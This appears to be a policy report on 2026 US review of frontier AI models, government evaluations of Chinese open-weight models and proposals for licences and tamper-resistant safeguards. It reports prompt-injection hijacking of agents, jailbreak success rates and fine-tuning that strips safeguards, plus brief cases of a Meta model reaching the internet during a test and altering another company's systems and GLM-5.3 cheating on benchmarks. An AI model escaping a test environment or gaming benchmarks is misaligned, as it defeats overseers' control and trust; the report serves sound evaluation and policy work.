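### The voluntary review framework of 2026

The administration returned to pre-release testing in 2026 because of cyber risk. Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a powerful model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).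 Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) that drafts had set the period at 90 days.

The review applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order did not define. Agencies including the National Security Agency had until 1 August to design a classified test of cyber abilities that would determine which models qualify. They also had to write the framework for the review. The Congressional Research Service warned that the programme could miss dangerous models if developers refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review period was too short.

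Officials presented the framework to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August but have not published it. Most public information about it comes from anonymous participants. Companies can choose whether to submit their models for testing. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. Xinhua cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies and the White House may interpret that phrase differently. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify.

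Companies may also feel pressure to accept review even though it is voluntary. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and some industry representatives told reporters that releasing a model without review would be risky.

### Which open models the framework leaves out

Several news organisations reported that the framework excludes open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exclusion applies "at least for now", and Xinhua reported that an open model could face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

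Reports differ on whether the exclusion covers only American models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exempt models as those made by US companies, and Xinhua's headline also refers to American models. But according to a Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told US companies that Chinese open models would also be exempt from testing. CNN and Dahlkamp et al. describe the exclusion without limiting it by country.

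Bloomberg's version is more likely to be right. If the framework covers only closed American models, as Xinhua itself reports, Chinese open models need no special exemption. The difference matters little in practice while submission is voluntary, because a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to give an unreleased model to American security agencies. It would matter more if Congress made the review compulsory, because an exemption for American models alone would then disadvantage Chinese developers.

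The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, which would make a safety review ineffective, and lighter treatment might encourage American companies to compete with Chinese open models. The second reason fits the comments of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wants the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. He also argued that any fixed set of regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours.

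Support for open models has been conditional. In July, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House was considering bans on particular Chinese models, while 25 companies signed a letter warning against early restrictions on open weights. Later that summer, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, which does not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

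The clearest statement of support came on 24 November 2026, when a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of open models, as chief executive the day before. The Reuters story, republished as HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026), confirms that the administration had told developers over the summer that open models would not go through the voluntary tests. The official announced no new measure. "Long-standing" is accurate if it refers to the Action Plan, but the administration was also considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

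### The exclusion and NTIA's reasoning

NTIA's report gives the exclusion some support. The agency wanted the government to study closed models because they show what open models will soon be able to do. If Anthropic's newest model can break into a type of industrial control system, current estimates of the lag in cyber abilities suggest that an open model will do the same in perhaps four to seven months. Testing the closed model gives officials that time to prepare. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyber benchmarks in July, so a review of open models then might have found little new.

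A review of American open models would also miss most of the important ones, because Chinese companies develop the strongest. And it would delay American developers, who are already behind. A 30-day review would have lengthened the 177-day lag of Amazon's Ergo by about a sixth.

NTIA recommended testing some open models before their developers publish the weights. It reasoned that a restriction works best before release, but evidence usually comes afterwards. Pre-release testing provides that evidence earlier without banning anything. An administration could reject all restrictions on open weights and still ask to see the most capable models a month before release.

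The option to add open models after a breakthrough does not close the gap. Without a test before release, officials may discover the breakthrough only once the weights are public, so the review would apply to the next model. They could rely on the developer's own tests or on results for a similar closed model, but neither would reveal abilities that come from unusual training data, such as those a model trained on biology might have. The reported framework concerns cyber abilities, so it would probably not examine a biological model anyway.

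The argument that removable safeguards make review pointless is also weak, because this review tests cyber abilities, which remain after someone removes a model's refusals. The 2023 order likewise classified models by what they could do without their safeguards. The argument would be a good objection to a review that only checked whether a model refuses harmful requests.

In June the government had an Anthropic model withdrawn, which it could not do with an open model. Missing a danger is therefore more serious with open models, yet the framework reviews only closed ones. This is tolerable while American open models are well behind the frontier, but it will be harder to defend if the administration succeeds in helping them catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has called for compulsory review of both kinds, though his company competes with cheap open models. A narrower change would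 be to invite American open developers into the existing voluntary review when their own tests show cyber abilities close to those of the best closed models.

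## How governments test models that are already public

The White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary review, so American officials usually test them after publication. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, and in July 2026 UK AISI measured how far leading open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Neither body needs the developer's permission to run these tests.

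### What an evaluator can do with the weights

A government can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but to test a hosted model it has to send its questions to the developer, which can record them or cut off the tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI took the weights from Hugging Face and never queried Z.ai's own service, which kept its private test questions from the developer. This matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

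A privately run copy of a model also scores worse than it should if it is badly configured, so CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics questions, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI warns that tests through a developer's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

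The weights also let an evaluator measure what a model can do without its safeguards. A hosted model is usually trained to refuse some requests, and its operator runs separate filters around it. CAISI's capability tests used versions of the leading American models with these filters switched off, which only their developers could have arranged. A downloaded model has no such filters unless the user adds them, and an evaluator can also weaken its refusals. Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and found that it still performed most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

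CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference for cyberattacks, because although GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, it never refused to work on any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw. The limitation is more serious for biology, because GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions that a modified version might answer. CAISI also checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

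### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The main ones since then are:

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks, plus censorship | best Chinese model at release, but below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks |
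| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in five areas | about 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | level with a US model six months older, or four months older on cyber |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | one exploit benchmark and one simulated network | well behind the leading US models on cyber |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | most cyber-capable open-weight model |

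The 2025 evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best US model outperformed the best DeepSeek model most in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

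CAISI found larger differences in security. Some attacks hide instructions in an email or document to hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these hidden instructions as agents built on leading US models. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

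Chinese developers have since narrowed part of this gap. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models it tested but not for as long as the closed American ones.

DeepSeek's costs relative to US models also changed. In 2025, a comparable US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model across 13 benchmarks. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, so the first report's price comparison was out of date within eight months.

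CAISI measures censorship by counting how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

The Kimi K3 test was unusual because the two governments ran it before Moonshot had published the weights. They released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. One was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, whereas the strongest models did so in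 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once it had access, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

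### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from item response theory, a method developed for testing people that uses exam results to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it.

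CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are then 9/14 to 1, a success rate of about 39%.

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind US models, CAISI compared it with earlier ones and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with US models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5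 scored 78%. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look worse.

A single ability score works poorly for a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight, so near-parity in mathematics offsets weakness in cyber tasks. It has since fitted a separate statistical model for cyber ability. GLM-5.2's estimated lag was about four months in cyber tasks, compared with about six months overall.

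### Criticisms of the design and the framing

CAISI described its results more carefully than some officials and journalists did. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* attributed the label to the report itself. CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest because it is part of a department that promotes American AI. Its later reports are more neutral, though, and its finding that DeepSeek had become cheaper did not help to promote American AI.

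The censorship test measures agreement with the Chinese government's narratives. It can show that a Chinese model repeats Chinese propaganda, but not whether an American model has political biases of its own. It is a reasonable test for an agency worried about Chinese influence, but it does not rank models by overall neutrality.

In its security comparisons, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters but tested the US models with the filters their developers include in the public versions. The results fairly represent what a company would face if it downloaded GLM-5.2 and added no filters. A company that buys access to GLM-5.2 from a cloud provider that adds its own filters might get better results.

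Some of the samples are small. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in one piece of software, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. In another test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for its US rivals (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The agencies did not name those rivals, so outsiders can't work out how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

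### How UK AISI measured the cyber lag

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave open and closed models the same tests. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

The tests covered 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In UK AISI's internal tests from January to September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

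UK AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, which gives the upper end of the headline range of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even at release. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

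The study probably makes the open models look slightly weaker than they are, because UK AISI did not tune its setup to maximize their performance and did not account for cost. At advertised prices, one run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed.

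UK AISI says its estimate does not apply to other abilities because it tested only cyber tasks. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 support this caution. Developers can train heavily for one skill, so a model that is four months behind in hacking may be much further behind in biology, or less far behind. A health ministry therefore cannot use the lag in cyber tasks to estimate how long it has to prepare for an open model that helps make a pathogen. UK AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

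### What follows a bad result

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what governments can do. In August 2026 the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, after the weights were released. It published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after that model became public.

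Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3's controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with CAISI's earlier result on how readily GLM-5.2 would build attacks.

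A government can respond to such a result with a warning. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September 2026, which congressional investigators used in their inquiry into Chinese models. A government can also use test results when it buys AI. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed with the federal government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, to support evaluation during procurement. Procurement evaluations affect federal agencies and their suppliers, but not a private company that has already built the model into its software.

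Test results could also reach companies through model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a card and 75% had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often relied on general disclaimers without describing what the developer had tested. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. For a small company choosing a model, CAISI's evaluation may be the only detailed safety test available.

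The most useful response is to prepare defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to meet basic security standards and use AI in their defences. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Open models can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safety restrictions on closed models stopped Hugging Face from using them to examine the malicious code. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, as The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注，中国能否凭借开放权重模型赢得世界？* reports.

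Governments cannot retrieve downloaded copies of a model after testing it, even in the EU, which has the power to evaluate models and order recalls. Rules that require tests before release would produce evidence earlier, but only about models from developers the rules cover.

### The lag as a warning period

Officials who treat the lag as a warning period, as NTIA proposed and UK AISI does for cyber defence, should plan for the short end of UK AISI's range, about four months. If they can test the closed model a month before its release, they have about five months.

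For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, the warning period lasted four to five months, within UK AISI's range, though UK AISI had declined to predict it.

Other tests of the same model have produced different results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is also based on GLM-5.3. In November the Israeli security firm A Security used purpose-built web applications to test two Chinese open models and five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws in each run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash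 found 93%, so both matched or beat every closed model in the test. A single company ran the test inside its own attack software and left out Anthropic's models. Still, defenders worried mainly about web applications might have had no warning period.

Benchmarks can also make the period look shorter than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the firm Irregular that cast doubt on some of the model's successes. A model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut may fail on a network it has not seen before.

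The lag between closed and open models is a poor forecast because evaluators can calculate it only after an open model has caught up. It also shrinks when a closed laboratory delays its releases, even if open developers make no progress. Some defenders need more than four months to replace old equipment, however accurate the forecast.

In November 2026 a joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It cited a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models for serious attacks, but not that the lag has disappeared, since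 an attacker does not need the newest model to break into a poorly protected bank.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that lag figures have little influence in Washington. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet policymakers keep describing China as about to catch up, and nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. She is writing about whether the United States could slow its own development, but the problem also affects the use of the lag as a warning. Officials would need to agree on responses in advance, as NTIA recommended. For example, they might plan to tell banks to patch certain systems within 60 days. Without such a plan, they would give the same general advice whether the lag was four months or eight.

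### CAISI's legal footing

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and assigned it to evaluate Chinese models. Because CAISI has no statute of its own, a later administration could change its work again or close it. The lack of a statute matters less for testing open-weight models than for testing closed ones, since CAISI needs no legal power to download a public file. It still needs money, staff and enough independence to publish results that its department may not like.

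A bill by Representative Obernolte would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. It appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre can hire.

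The committee approved the bill, but it still needs to pass the full House and the Senate. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, and CAISI will continue to depend on the administration's support and its yearly budget.

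## Proposals for licences, pre-release review and mandatory safeguards

CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 after the model was available for anyone to download. Several American proposals would move testing to before a model's release and give someone the power to act on the results. They include release licences, compulsory review of open and closed models, staged release, and a requirement to build in safeguards that survive modification. Neither Congress nor any state has enacted any of these proposals. They differ in who decides, what evidence the decision rests on, and what happens to a model that fails.

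### A licence to release

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licences in 2023. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit it. Companies would mostly submit evidence about their own practices rather than about a particular model's capabilities.

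The framework has no provision on open weights or on models that test badly. Presumably a company without a licence could not offer its model at all. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy suggested filling the gap by having the licensing body examine which parts of the model the developer intended to share and with whom, along with evidence on dangerous abilities such as writing malware or designing bioweapons. Publishing the weights would then need its own justification.

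The senators' example, GPT-4, is now weaker than many downloadable models, so a licensing law would need a threshold that moves.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part in the testing, and the bill's definition of deployment expressly includes open-source release. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

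The bill does not set a standard that models must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then publish the weights regardless of the findings. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, to Congress within 360 days.

The bill could also unintentionally cover small developers who modify existing models. It treats as a developer anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commerce, but does not define the phrase. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model above the threshold and posts the result might have to join the programme or face the same minimum fine as a large laboratory. California avoided this problem in SB 53 by counting the computation each developer uses itself.

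In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party tests of AI models for cyber, biological and other risks, and asked that the government be given the power, which it lacked, to block models with unacceptable risks (Fiegerman, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Most regulated industries can recall a faulty product, but open weights cannot be recalled, so the government would have to rely entirely on its decision before release. A licence is therefore more useful for open-weight models, though a bad licensing office would also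 do more harm.

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify models rather than the models themselves. These organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an organisation could lose its licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Organisations would therefore have a reason to be stricter about open releases, because developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

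### Mandatory review of open and closed models

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to the reported exclusion of open models from the administration's voluntary review. He wants Congress to require a permanent, publicly accountable review of both open and closed models. The government would assess each model before and after deployment, and any model that failed would be banned.

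MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after the model had gone on sale. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the exclusion would exempt that version from review. MacCarthy finds that senseless, and he is right about the logic, because publishing the weights doesn't make a model behave better and removes the developer's ability to correct it.

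Opponents reply that review is pointless because users can remove the safeguards that reviewers approved. MacCarthy cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a modified Chinese open model how to make a dangerous virus and got an answer, though he does not say whether it was correct. He responds that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation. This is a weak reply, since the operator of a hosted model can close the account of a customer who tries it. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model without its safeguards.

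Deciding what counts as failing is harder. MacCarthy would have companies reduce risks "to acceptable levels", but he does not say what level is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues favour tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models, as does the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The Centre adds that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. A model released this way would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense, though one careless or dishonest user could make its weights public.

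### Release in stages

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* leaves the decision with the developer. The American laboratory, which publishes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposes widening access step by step and stopping wherever the evidence runs out:

- selected users get access through an API, and defenders use the time to find and fix weaknesses;
- vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the company's servers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks;
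- vetted safety researchers get full access to the model's internals;
- the public gets monitored access;
- the company publishes the weights.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model need not reach the last one. Until the last stage, the company can still watch how people use the model and withdraw it. A model that fails stays at its current stage, and the company can reconsider moving it on once defences have improved.

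The laboratory ran its own tests of Inkling for weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and general misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the model before release: Scale AI for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Finally, the laboratory fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the dangerous-capability tests again. These versions performed no better than comparable open models, so the laboratory published the weights.

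Testing a deliberately unsafe version is the most valuable part of this procedure, and reviewers in a compulsory system should copy it. The weak part is the marginal-risk standard. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling added material risk beyond existing open models, a test that allows many small increases to accumulate. The outside testers also had no veto. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop progress, and it promises a fuller framework.

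Competition also limits how long a company can delay the next stage of a release. Open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by roughly four to seven months, so if a developer keeps a frontier model on its own servers for a year, someone else will probably publish an equivalent. Releasing the developer's own weights would then add little risk, and the marginal-risk standard would favour release even if defenders were not ready. A government could set a minimum length for each stage, but only developers under its jurisdiction would have to comply.

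### Safeguards that survive modification

The fourth design would let a developer publish weights only if the model stayed safe after others had altered it. The vetoed SB 1047 came close to this by imposing a duty of reasonable care on developers.

Most existing safeguards could not meet a strict safeguard requirement. Developers usually add them after the main training run, and according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (small updates to the weights) consistently undo them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

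Their filter worked in two stages. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the main training set. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove, using less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped items that models could answer without reading the question. The filtered models scored at about chance in a harder format that kept them from comparing the options. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

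They then attacked the models and compared filtering with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | largely resists | gives way far sooner | largely resists |
| Relevant passage supplied with the question | fails | resists | resists |
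| Fine-tuning and a supplied passage together | fails | fails | fails |

Filtering withstood over ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the methods applied after training. It also survived fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking. Ordinary users, such as a hospital adapting a filtered model to its own notes, will therefore not accidentally bring the dangerous knowledge back.

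The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training, and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $100, which is little for a serious adversary. The study does not establish whether the safeguard would withstand a $100,000 attack, and the Evo case, in which someone retrained a DNA model on virus data its developers had left out, is a reason to doubt that it would. The failure with supplied passages is less worrying, because someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. But a model could still help a novice understand and combine papers, which multiple-choice questions do not measure.

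The size of the models in the study is another limit. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a stronger model may be able to work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines raises this possibility and treats filtering as a research question, not an established solution, though it cites another 2025 study with similar results. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering their data, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Amodei points to newer work by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on "modular training strategies", but gives no figures.

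Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cyberattacks. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology rests on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Finding flaws in software draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. A safeguard mandate is therefore hardest to justify for cyberattacks, even though they are the area with the strongest current evidence of danger from open models.

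To impose the duty, a regulator would have to specify which knowledge to exclude, which attack a model must withstand and what score counts as failure. If the rule required resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a filtered model might pass. If the test also included supplied passages, every model in the study would fail, and the duty would amount to a ban on open release. Because filtering happens before training, a developer could fix a failure only by training the model again, possibly at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rule would have to be in place before training began. For now, a narrow duty to filter biological data and disclose the method looks defensible, but nobody knows how to meet a general duty to make models tamper-proof.

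### What a ban could reach

Licences and compulsory review both depend on being able to keep a model out of circulation if it is refused a licence or fails review. The law can forbid an American developer from publishing a model it has not yet released, but restricting a model is harder when its weights are already public or its developer is abroad.

MacCarthy argues that a ban would still work reasonably well. People get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. The banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary firms would not use it. He compares this with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some offenders ignore them.

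The comparison makes the ban look easier to enforce than it would be. Platforms can find known abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints, but fine-tuning or compressing a model produces a new file that no longer matches. Models are also useful to people with no criminal purpose, so fewer people would feel bound to delete them. Weights have also leaked before, including those of a Meta model that the company had not meant to give to everyone, after which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta.

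A ban that binds cloud companies would considerably reduce the use of a model as large as Kimi K3 but would have little effect on one small enough to run on a gaming computer.

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei argues that forbidding US businesses to use open models would not reduce attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. This is persuasive against a ban on commercial use but less so against a ban on hosting, which makes a model harder for everyone to get, including casual criminals.

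MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the real gap and proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks. He would also bar any model, open or closed, from the American market unless it complied with US safety rules. That would give the US government some leverage over a foreign company that sells services to Americans, but much less over one that gives its weights away and earns its money at home.

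A ban would also affect people outside the United States. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what it would mean for digital sovereignty. An order to Hugging Face could cut off a ministry in Europe or a university in India that had chosen an open model partly to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. They could keep the copies they already had, which is one more reason a ban would be incomplete.

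### The kill switch bill and downloaded weights

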